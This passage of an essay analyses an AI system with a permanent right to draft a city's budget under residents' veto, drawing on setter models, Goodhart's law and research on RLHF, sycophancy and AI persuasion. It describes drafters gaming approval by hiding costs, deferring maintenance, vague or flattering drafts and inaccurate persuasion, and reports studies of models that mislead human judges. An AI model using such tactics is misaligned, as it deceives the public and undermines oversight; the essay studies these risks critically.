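If last year's budget is the default, each budget residents approve becomes the one they keep if they veto the next proposal. Once they have approved 70, a majority would prefer to go back to 50, but only the drafter can propose that. The drafter proposes nothing, so the budget stays at 70.

A temporary rise in demand can then raise the budget permanently. Suppose the flood comes when the budget is already 70, and raises the median voter's ideal point from 50 to 80. She will accept up to 90, so the drafter gets the full 90 it seeks. When the repairs are finished she wants 50 again, but the default is now 90. If the law had fixed the default at 30, the drafter would have needed a new approval at that point and could have got no more than 70.

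This also happens when no rule requires it. The Barnett formula, which adjusts public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, began in 1978 as a temporary measure and has been used ever since (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017, *Dynamics of Policymaking*).

In a model that David Baron published in 1996, each approved policy remains in force until members of a legislature replace it, and over time policy converges on the median member's ideal point. It converges because the right to propose moves from one member to another. Someone who wants 50 eventually gets to propose it, and once it passes, no majority will vote to leave it. But in a city where the only drafter wants 90, someone who wants 50 never gets to propose it.

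Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan (2014) compared spending that continues until somebody changes it with spending that stops unless politicians renew it. In their model, two parties divide a budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. Continuing the public good's funding by default protects it from whichever party is in power, and can leave both parties better off. This works when the parties are patient, do not disagree too much about the value of the public good, and often replace each other in power. The last condition does not hold when an AI system has a permanent right to draft policy.

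Buisseret and Bernhardt show that a proposer who considers how today's policy will affect tomorrow's vote sometimes asks for less than it could get. Suppose the budget is 30 and the median voter's ideal point is 50, but the drafter knows that new housing will raise it to 60 next year. If the drafter takes 70 now, residents will refuse any increase next year, because 70 is already more than they want. If it leaves the budget at 30 for a year, it can then ask for 90. Its total spending will match what it would have spent by taking 70 at the end of the third year, and exceed it from the fourth. Residents might mistake the year of waiting for restraint.

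Politicians sometimes refuse a small gain because it would make a larger one harder. In 1969, left-wing Labour MPs who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat a government plan that would only have weakened it. One of them, Michael Foot, feared that a reformed chamber would seem more legitimate and last longer.

Inflation can undo some of the lock-in. Suppose the default is last year's budget in cash terms, as in Oregon's safety net, and prices rise by 3 per cent a year. The median voter would refuse to top up a budget of 70 until its real value fell just below 50, in the twelfth year. After that, the drafter could win small increases, but never enough to raise the budget much above 51 in today's money.

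A frozen default is therefore an easy way to stop a permanent drafter from keeping old gains, at least if the median voter's wishes stay the same and she understands what inflation does. It works slowly, and it cuts useful programmes as readily as wasteful ones. It has no effect on rules that aren't set in money terms, such as a ban on cars in the centre.

### A default close to what residents want

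Since a default of 50 leaves the drafter nothing to gain, the city could try setting it there. It would first have to find out what the median voter wants. For a single number such as the total budget, it could ask every resident to write down an amount and take the middle one. Nobody would gain by exaggerating. For example, a resident who wants 65 is already above the middle, so writing 100 wouldn't move it.

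But once the city has found that number, it has little reason to use it only as a default. It could enact a total of 50 and ask the AI system to design the best transport network for that money. I think this objection succeeds for anything residents can decide by choosing a point on a single scale.

Setting the default at the median voter's preference works less well where that preference can't be identified. A city can't ask residents to identify the middle one of ten thousand possible timetables, and when the options differ in several ways, there may be no median. The city may still be able to write a default that most people find tolerable. The default doesn't have to be exact, because in the setter model an error of 5 in the default leaves the median voter only 5 units worse off.

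A good default also leaves the drafter some power if its plans are better than anyone else's. Suppose the default has the right total but a clumsy timetable, and every resident would value the AI's better timetable as much as getting 10 closer to her ideal budget. The median voter will then accept a total of 60, which is 10 more than she wants. The better timetable only makes up for the excess spending, so she ends up no better off than under the default. The more skilful the AI is, the further it can move the budget from her ideal.

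The default would also go out of date, as Oregon's limits from 1916 did.

### Who writes the default

A drafter that writes both the proposal and the default controls the whole choice. It can offer residents a choice between 90 and 10, and the median voter will approve 90. Even if the city forbids this, a drafter that writes the budget every year can make the default worse without changing its total. It could fund the night buses through contracts that end on 31 December, so that rejecting the next budget would cancel them. It could also put off repairs until last year's amount is no longer enough to keep the trams running.

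An honest drafter might do the same things for good reasons, since short contracts are sometimes cheaper. Before the AI writes its next draft, the city could ask an independent auditor to report which services would stop if residents refused it, and why. If that list had grown every year, residents would have reason to suspect the drafter, even if each contract looked sensible.

Someone also has to explain the default to voters. If a city let the AI system write the ballot explanation, the system could encourage mistakes like the one Oregon's voters made when they overlooked state aid.

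Oregon's legislature changed the required ballot explanations in almost every session for 15 years. Some people wanted a very short question, so that districts would have to make their case before polling day. Others wanted more detail on the ballot because many voters would arrive without having heard that case. The legislature worried that confused voters would vote no or not vote at all. The Legislative Revenue Office concluded that better wording alone would not keep the schools open.

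## Why winning approval is not the same as serving the public

A drafter that aims for more spending than residents want will propose more, up to the point where they would veto it. If the city instead gives its AI system no aim except approval, the system has no preferred budget of its own, but it can still serve residents badly. This is partly because "approval" can be defined in several ways, and partly because a draft can win approval for reasons unrelated to its merits.

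### Passing, winning big and rating well

Suppose residents' ideal points lie evenly between 0 and 100, so the median is 50, and the default is 30. If the drafter proposes 70, the halfway point between proposal and default is 50, and the 50 per cent of residents above it vote yes. A proposal of 50 lowers the halfway point to 40 and wins 60 per cent. A proposal of 32 wins 69 per cent. For any budget b above 30:

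yes vote = 100 − (b + 30)/2 per cent

The yes vote grows as b falls towards 30, so a drafter that maximizes the yes vote proposes almost no change. Nearly everyone who wants more than 30 will accept a small increase, but each larger increase loses the votes of some residents who wanted only a small one.

With the same voters and default, a setter that wanted 90 would propose 70, which is 20 more than the median voter wants. The vote-maximising drafter proposes 32, which is 18 less than she wants. This leaves her almost as badly off, but the result looks like strong public support. The drafter does move the budget in the right direction. If each approved budget became the next default and the smallest possible change were 2, the city would reach 50 after ten years, a delay that may be bearable for a bus timetable but not for a flood barrier.

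A drafter whose only goal is to get its draft passed can propose anything above 30, up to 70. That goal gives it no reason to prefer 50 to 35, so somebody has to give it a second instruction for choosing among the drafts that would pass, and that instruction becomes its real aim. If the drafter is unsure how residents will vote, it also has a reason to seek a safe margin, which pushes its proposal back towards 32.

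The city could ask for ratings instead. If each resident's rating falls by one point for every point between the budget and her ideal, the average rating is highest when the budget is 50.

| What the drafter aims for | Budget | Yes vote | Average distance from residents' ideal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Anything above 30, up to 70 | 50 to 70% | 25 to 29 |
| The largest yes vote | 32 | 69% | 28 |
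| The highest average rating | 50 | 60% | 25 |

Ratings do best here, and unlike a yes-or-no vote, they also show how strongly people feel. Someone about to lose her only accessible bus stop can give a draft the lowest mark. But people with less at stake can give the same mark to sway the result. A resident who wants a budget of 65 can rate a budget of 50 as terrible to pull the budget up, whereas in a single vote between two budgets, she would gain nothing by voting against her real preference.

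### When a measure becomes a target

If residents like one budget much more than another, it usually suits them better, though approval may become weaker evidence of this when the drafter is told to write whatever they will like most. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Schools that teach to the test are the usual example. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) describes similar failures in fields as far apart as economics and ecology.

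*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The simplest is selection on error, which the paper calls *regressional*. A draft's score reflects both its worth and residents' mistakes in judging it, so the highest-scoring draft is usually one they overrated. A city that surveys residents about ten bus plans should expect the winner to be slightly worse than its score suggests, even if the survey treated all ten fairly.

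In the *extremal* variant, a pattern that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, uses the example of height and basketball. Tall people tend to be better players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, needed leg braces to walk. When human planners wrote the budgets, the clearest ones may also have been the best, because a planner has to understand a bus network to explain it simply. But clarity is weak evidence of quality in a draft that an AI system has rewritten a thousand times to make it pleasant to read.

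In the *causal* variant, two things go together but neither causes the other. Perhaps good budgets used to have long appendices because careful planners gathered more evidence. A drafter could lengthen the appendices without planning more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a system learns to give longer answers because informative answers tend to be long.

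In the *adversarial* variant, other people exploit the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, which they say may be untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. If the city pays a company to run its drafter and bases the fee on the share of drafts that pass, the company can earn more by submitting dozens of harmless parking rules. Garrabrant suggests that keeping a measure secret sometimes helps, but a city can't do that with a public vote.

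### How much of a high score is merit

Selection on error can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let a draft's approval score be its true worth plus an error:

score = worth + error

Suppose that worth and error both follow a normal distribution, are independent of each other and have the same variance, and that both average zero. If a draft scores 3, nothing suggests that worth contributed more of the 3 than error did. On average each contributed half, so the draft's expected worth is 1.5. More generally:

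expected worth = score × variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of error)

A score of 3 implies an expected worth of 2.25 if the errors have a third of the variance of worth, but only 0.75 if they have three times the variance of worth.

If this is the only problem, the city should still choose the draft with the highest score, because half of 3 is more than half of 2. But it shouldn't expect the draft to be as good as its score.

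Transport planners have argued about this effect. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that large projects tend to cost more and deliver less than forecast, and they blamed deliberate misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that even unbiased forecasts produce this pattern when planners use them to choose projects. A stricter standard makes the chosen projects fall further short of their forecasts on average, but it also selects better projects. They illustrated this with 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They added random errors to the projects' costs and benefits and picked the 100 that appeared to be the best value for money. Even with large errors, these were far better than a random selection.

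They don't deny that some promoters lie. Their argument means only that a city can't infer manipulation just because approved budgets turn out worse than residents hoped.

It is less reassuring when errors depend on worth. Hiding a cost can make a draft both worse and more popular, so the largest errors may belong to the worst drafts. The formula then becomes:

expected worth = score × (variance of worth + covariance) / variance of score

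The covariance, which measures how worth and error move together, is negative if worse drafts get more undeserved approval. Suppose worth has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, so the multiplier is (1 − 1.5)/2, or −0.25. A draft that scores 3 then has an expected worth of −0.75, which means that the most popular drafts are, on average, worse than the typical draft.

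With normal distributions, this reversal can happen only if errors vary more than worth does. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if worth varies more, choosing higher scores keeps increasing expected worth, whatever the covariance. An AI drafter might well push a city in the wrong direction because it can present the same bus plan in hundreds of ways. The plan is worth the same in every version, but residents' errors in judging it may vary widely.

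### When stronger selection stops helping

Normal distributions make huge errors very rare. Suppose instead that worth and ordinary error each have a variance of 1, but that one draft in a thousand is also presented misleadingly, which adds 10 to its score. If the city accepts drafts that score at least 3, about 6 per cent of the accepted drafts are misleading, and the average worth of all accepted drafts is about 1.7. If the city raises the minimum to 6, other drafts hardly ever reach it, so about 99 per cent of the accepted drafts are misleading. The average worth then drops to 0.04, barely better than that of a draft picked at random.

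In this example, a bar well above 10 would help again, because every misleading presentation adds exactly 10 and only a good draft could score much more. With a *heavy-tailed* error, however, there is always some rarer draft with an even larger error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error is independent of worth and has a sufficiently heavier tail than worth does, raising the bar without limit brings the expected worth of the accepted drafts back down to the average of all drafts, so selection achieves nothing. With light-tailed errors and no upper limit on worth, stricter selection can increase expected worth indefinitely.

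Selecting options by score can also be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that if errors have a thicker power-law tail than worth, higher scores go with lower worth among the top-scoring options. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mostly where worth is low, so expected worth falls towards its minimum as the required score rises. In one version, doubling the required score cuts expected worth to about a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that such results cover only particular families of distributions but suggest that the tails' relative thickness matters most.

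It is uncertain how far this applies to a vote. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded measure prevents the catastrophic case, and vote share cannot exceed 100 per cent. But a drafter that maximises vote share will still choose a misleading draft that would win 90 per cent over a sound one that would win 70. The drafter may also rank its drafts by an internal score with no upper limit, such as predicted enthusiasm. Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score text and found that their errors were probably light-tailed, but this is weak evidence of how badly a city's residents might misjudge a budget.

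### Ways to win approval without merit

The easiest way for an AI drafter to win approval without serving the public is to move money from things residents don't notice to things they do. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a system maximises a measure that omits some of what people value. If resources are limited, the system reduces everything the measure omits to the lowest possible level. As long as the city spends anything on bridge inspections that nobody notices, the drafter can gain approval by moving that money to new buses.

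An adaptation of one of Neth's numerical examples shows when this does harm. Let x be the quality of visible services and y the quality of maintenance, both at least 0. The city can afford any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is no more than 20, and residents' true benefit is x + y. A city that starts with 3 of each has a benefit of 6. A drafter that maximizes only x cuts maintenance to 0 and raises services to about 4.25, so the benefit falls to about 4.25. But a badly run city that starts with 2 of each has a benefit of only 4, so it ends up slightly better off.

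Neth uses the second case to show that neglecting part of what people value isn't always worse than what came before. The harm depends on how far the neglected part can fall. If a law kept maintenance at 2 or above, the drafter could raise services to 4, and the benefit would be 6 again. Such a law helps only with neglect that legislators anticipated.

A drafter can also win approval by postponing necessary spending. If it delays tram repairs by three years, it can pay for lower fares now, and the breakdowns will come long after the vote. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. If the city's residents behave similarly, a drafter that learns from their votes will learn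 to underfund flood defences.

Vague drafts can win votes from people who want opposite things. If a budget promises to "modernise the night network", residents who want more night buses and residents who want to replace them with subsidised taxis may both vote yes. Whoever carries out the budget then chooses between buses and taxis, and that may be the AI system itself. Leaving some details open is sensible when nobody knows next year's fuel prices, but a drafter that seeks votes has a reason to be vague even when it could be precise.

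A long draft can impress people who don't read it and tire those who do. A 900-page budget looks thorough, and a bus route closure on page 640 will lose it few votes because few residents will read that far. The veto gives the drafter little reason to write a shorter budget unless residents reject budgets that are too long to read.

Framing can change people's answers without changing any facts. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When participants read that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When others read that 400 people would certainly die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. A drafter has to choose some description of its budget, and if it tests many, it will find the one most likely to win approval.

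Finally, a drafter can buy off the people most likely to object. Compensating residents for losing a bus route is fair, but a drafter that wants votes will compensate people according to their power to defeat the budget rather than how much they lose. A well-organised street may get new paving in return for a slightly longer walk to the bus, while children and foreign residents who depend on the same bus get nothing because they can't vote.

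A system that generates many drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval may use all of these methods without intending to deceive anyone. The pressure to use them is greatest when the system seeks the largest vote or the highest rating. A system that only needs a draft to pass can stop once one has enough support.

### If consent is what counts

All of this assumes that a budget has some worth apart from what residents think of it, which a democrat may reject. Residents disagree about how much buses matter compared with roads, and no neutral expert can settle the question. Anyone who overrules a vote because of the budget's "true worth" is imposing one more opinion. On this *proceduralist* view, a law is legitimate because people made or accepted it through a fair procedure, whatever its other merits. If so, approval is not a proxy for some other goal, and it makes no sense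 to complain that the drafter pursued approval instead of that goal.

This objection is serious and seems right for some decisions. If residents want yellow trams, there is nothing more to find out about which colour is best. The objection is also a useful warning against auditors who treat their own estimate of a budget's worth as the public interest.

But residents can legitimately adopt a budget that turns out to be foolish. When a bridge closes because nobody inspected it, someone who voted for the budget will probably say that she made a mistake, which would be odd if her approval had made the budget good. Her vote was a judgement about how to get a bridge she could cross.

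The proceduralist also needs conditions for valid consent. A patient hasn't validly consented to an operation if the surgeon concealed its risks. If a city accepts the same standard, a count of yes votes is only evidence that residents gave valid consent. A drafter can raise the count by hiding a budget's costs from residents, but this makes their consent less valid. The Goodhart problem therefore returns even if no one claims that a budget has a true worth.

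Another problem is that several different budgets can win consent. In the opening example, a majority would accept 32, 50 or 65 over the default of 30. If acceptance alone makes a budget legitimate, all three are legitimate, and the theory gives the drafter no reason to offer 50. A proceduralist might answer that a fair procedure would let residents choose among the three. That seems correct, but it is an argument against giving them only a veto. Proceduralists usually base their view on citizens' equal say over the law, and residents who can't propose anything have an equal say only over whether to reject a proposal.

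### Approval after reflection

The drafter could instead aim for the approval residents would give if they were well informed and had time to think. In *Approval directed agents*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano develops this idea for AI systems in general. He describes a system that estimates how a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the system predicts her ratings, the person doesn't have to rate every action, though the system can consult her when the stakes are high.

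In the city, the system would write the budget it expects residents to rate highest after studying the full accounts for a week. Moving the bridge money to new buses would no longer help it win approval, as long as residents could discover the move within that week. Christiano also expects this design's failures to be mild. If the person judging the system is careless, it does mediocre work, which she can notice and correct unless she has approved actions that conceal the problem.

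The way people rate plans also affects which risks a system takes. Christiano imagines a system deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. It believes its overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If she gives the best action full marks and everything else zero, the system will drive across, because that is 99 per cent likely to be the best action. To prevent this, she needs to mark a collapse far below an unnecessary detour. Residents who rate budgets would likewise have to mark a disaster, however unlikely, far below an unnecessary precaution.

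Christiano acknowledges several of the method's limits. A system that needs a person's approval acts only on ideas that both it and the person rate highly, so it can do no better than the weaker judge of the two. An excellent timetable whose advantages no resident could recognise, even after a week, would lose to a more obvious one. The system might also find actions that people rate highly only because they misunderstand them. Christiano proposes rating each internal step of the system's reasoning for approval too, so that looking for such misunderstandings would itself earn a bad rating. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build a capable system this way.

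*Abstract approval-direction* argues that the evaluator needs to know everything the AI system knows, and nothing more. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, she only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the system's evidence. This makes the task more realistic, but it still demands a great deal of residents when the system has analysed years of ticket sales and repair records.

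Someone also has to train the system on real judgements, perhaps from people who have worked on a question for a week with AI help. Christiano is unsure whether that would inform them well enough. He also mentions a worry that a system might optimise its proposals so thoroughly that merely looking at one would distort a person's judgement. In that case, studying the draft for longer could make their judgement worse.

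A proceduralist will object that hypothetical approval isn't consent. The objection is strong here, because a drafter allowed to act on what residents would conclude after reflection can treat every refusal as a failure to think hard enough. It is therefore safer for the drafter to aim for reflective approval when writing drafts than to substitute it for the vote. The city could ask randomly chosen residents to study some of the drafts for a week, then compare their verdicts with the system's predictions. If a panel turned against a draft that most people seemed likely to approve, the city could publish the panel's reasons before the vote so residents could weigh them.

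## What AI systems do when they are optimised for human approval

Developers have trained language models on human approval for several years, so there is some evidence of how this training affects them. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A city that trained its drafting AI on surveys of residents would do much the same, with predicted votes in place of predicted preferences.

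### Too much training on predicted approval

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes an experiment on how far a developer can push this. Asking people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton let one reward model, the "gold standard", stand in for them. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised language models against those, and tracked the gold score as training went on. It rose at first, then peaked and fell, although the score that the training was maximising kept improving. For reinforcement learning, they fitted this formula:

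gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and on how much data it learned from. The gain is largest when log d = α/β − 1 and falls back to zero when log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. If α is 3 and β is 1, the gain peaks at d = 7.4 and returns to zero at d = 20.1, beyond which the model is worse than it was before the training.

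If a city's AI drafter behaved like this, training it on approval would improve its budgets at first, but further training would undo the improvement. The city could not use the predicted vote to decide when to stop training.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports that correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so limiting the length of an approval-seeking AI's drafts may not help either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data. This matters because a city that votes once a year collects its citizens' verdicts very slowly.

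These experiments differ greatly from a vote on policy. They involve no citizens, and they define "true" quality by another model's scores. They give a reason to expect a turning point, but they don't show where it would occur in a city.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge a small language model's work on two tasks. In one, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The judges had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

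After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges approved the model's answers more often, by 6 or 9 percentage points depending on the reward model, and its programs by 14 points, but the work was hardly more correct. The judges misjudged 31 per cent of the programs written before RLHF and 46 per cent of those written after it. When answering questions about stories, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence. Its programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that judges tend to run. A budget could pass residents' checks in the same way if the total and the fares look right and the mistake is in the repair schedule.

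The result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model usually saw only the beginning of one, and in about 87 per cent of cases that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. Because the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer, training could only teach the language model to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

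They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They found that the newer model no longer lost accuracy even when they cut the stories short again, though it hardly did better than guessing, so the missing text can't fully explain the earlier loss of accuracy. In the programming task, the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might by itself have produced dense, unreadable code.

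Wen told the critics that the reward models were not given the stories because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full stories either. I think that setup is a poor match for normal RLHF, but it fits a citywide vote rather well. Residents vote on a budget without seeing the repair records, much as the reward model scored answers without access to the story. The drafter would be better placed than Wen's model because it does have the records, and honest work could win it votes wherever residents can recognise the benefit. The incentive to write proposals that merely sound right is strongest on matters residents can't check.

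Misleading people doesn't require false statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48 per cent. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a test called Marketplace. A transport budget written this way could mislead citizens even if a fact-checker approved every sentence.

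### Flattery

Optimising for approval can also reward a system for agreeing with people, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that human judges were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's existing beliefs. It also mentions a 2025 test in which models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time.

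Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. Suppose residents wrongly believe that a bridge needs no repairs, and the drafter can either go along with this or correct it. Let p be the share of its drafts that go along with the mistake before training, and suppose that such drafts score one point more than the others. If β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores (it is unrelated to the β in the previous formula), the share after training is:

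new share = p × e^β / (p × e^β + 1 − p)

| Share of drafts that accept the mistake before training | After mild training (β = 1) | After strong training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% |

A small bonus for agreement therefore has a large effect on an undecided drafter and a much smaller one on a drafter that already corrected the mistake nearly every time. Real scores vary from draft to draft. The general result, which allows for this variation, is that sycophancy rises if agreeable answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found reward models that favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

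They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This is a good solution when a belief is plainly false. But someone has to decide which beliefs are false, and in a city that person would be deciding which of the voters' opinions the AI drafter should resist.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Trials with a small group of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

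This is the closest of these cases to a drafter learning from public approval, because the ratings came from ordinary users and the company acted on them. It is partly reassuring, since people noticed the flattery quickly and OpenAI could still return to the earlier version. But a thumbs-up is one person's reaction to an answer written for her, while a drafter writing a budget has to please many people at once. Its flattery would probably be less obvious, perhaps a paragraph telling each neighbourhood that it has been patient for too long.

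People who can't see the flattery may even prefer it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI system. Those who got the sycophantic version were less willing to repair the conflict afterwards, but they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. One possible reason is that its answers included less about the other person and their point of view. If the city's drafter consulted residents one at a time, it could get good ratings from opponents of a bus lane by never mentioning the people who would use it.

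### Training a model to win votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the votes of simulated voters. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote campaign statements based on the biographies of real American candidates. For each candidate, 20 simulated voters each chose between two statements. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning statements. In a variant, they also trained them to predict the reasons the voters gave. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the statements for disinformation and for populist language, such as talk of a "radical" enemy attacking the Constitution.

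| Model and training | Vote share against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation | Statements with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning texts | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, texts and reasons | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, winning texts | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, texts and reasons | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

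The paper's summary pairs a 4.9-point gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation, but these figures come from different models. The best-performing Llama gained 4.9 points with 26.2 per cent more disinformation, a relative increase that amounts to about 13 extra misleading statements in every thousand. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

El and Zou present this as an effect of competition, but the two statements that the voters compared in training came from the same model. A sole drafter would therefore face the same kind of selection if it wrote several budgets and kept the one with the best predicted vote.

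The study's weak point is its voters, who were all played by GPT-4o mini from short biographies and had no outside knowledge to help them catch a false claim. When El and Zou described the voters by age, income and similar facts instead, the models gained even more votes and populist language rose by 19 per cent on average. Disinformation did not rise on average, falling by 12 per cent in one case and rising by 8 per cent in another. The trade-off between votes and truth may therefore depend heavily on who is voting.

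El and Zou tested one of their models on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56 per cent of comparisons. No real voter read the campaign statements. Writing a campaign statement also doesn't involve deciding anything about buses, so the experiment is evidence about how a drafter might learn to present a budget, but little evidence about what it would put in one.

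### A drafter that explains its own draft

In the setter model, what residents want is fixed. If the drafter also explains the budget to them, it may be able to change what they will accept.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Models told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be persuasive.

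Only 62 per cent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, against 78 per cent with other instructions. Hackenburg's team also built a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, and had the system send the highest-scoring of at least 12. A drafter that tests many explanations of a budget would work similarly. For the open models in the study, the reward model added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

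The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a city could have someone check the drafter's explanations without making them much less convincing. A rule against lying would also leave most of the drafter's persuasive power intact.

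*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports further experiments comparing newer models with people. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
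|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it didn't help them significantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and in messages of about 50 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate test, participants could donate money from a £1 bonus. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

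In the earlier example, with a median ideal point of 50 and a default of 30, the median voter will accept at most 70. If the drafter's explanation moves her ideal point to 55, the limit rises to 80. The limit also rises to 80 if her ideal point stays at 50 but the drafter convinces her that a refusal would effectively leave the city with 20, because contracts would lapse and repairs would cost more. The Oregon voters who overlooked state aid similarly underestimated what a refusal would leave them with, though no AI had persuaded them.

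A drafter may need to convince only a small share of voters. If residents' ideal points again lie evenly between 0 and 100, a budget of 80 would win 45 per cent of the vote against the default of 30. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. If a fifth of the budget's opponents talked to the drafter and changed their minds at that rate, the budget would gain about 5.3 percentage points and pass with 50.3 per cent.

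That calculation assumes conditions that favour the drafter. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. Most residents would not spend 14 minutes discussing a transport budget with the system that wrote it. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months.

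However, a vote takes only one day. If residents approve 80 while the effect lasts, they may be stuck with it as the next default even after they go back to wanting 50.

Persuasion could also help residents. Someone who thinks the bridge is sound should change her mind when the drafter shows her the inspection report. But participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. So residents could not rely on their own suspicion to spot dishonest explanations. Having someone else explain the budget would at least stop the drafter from arguing its own case, and limiting the length and speed of its replies also looks worthwhile.

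### Statements that people recognise as their own

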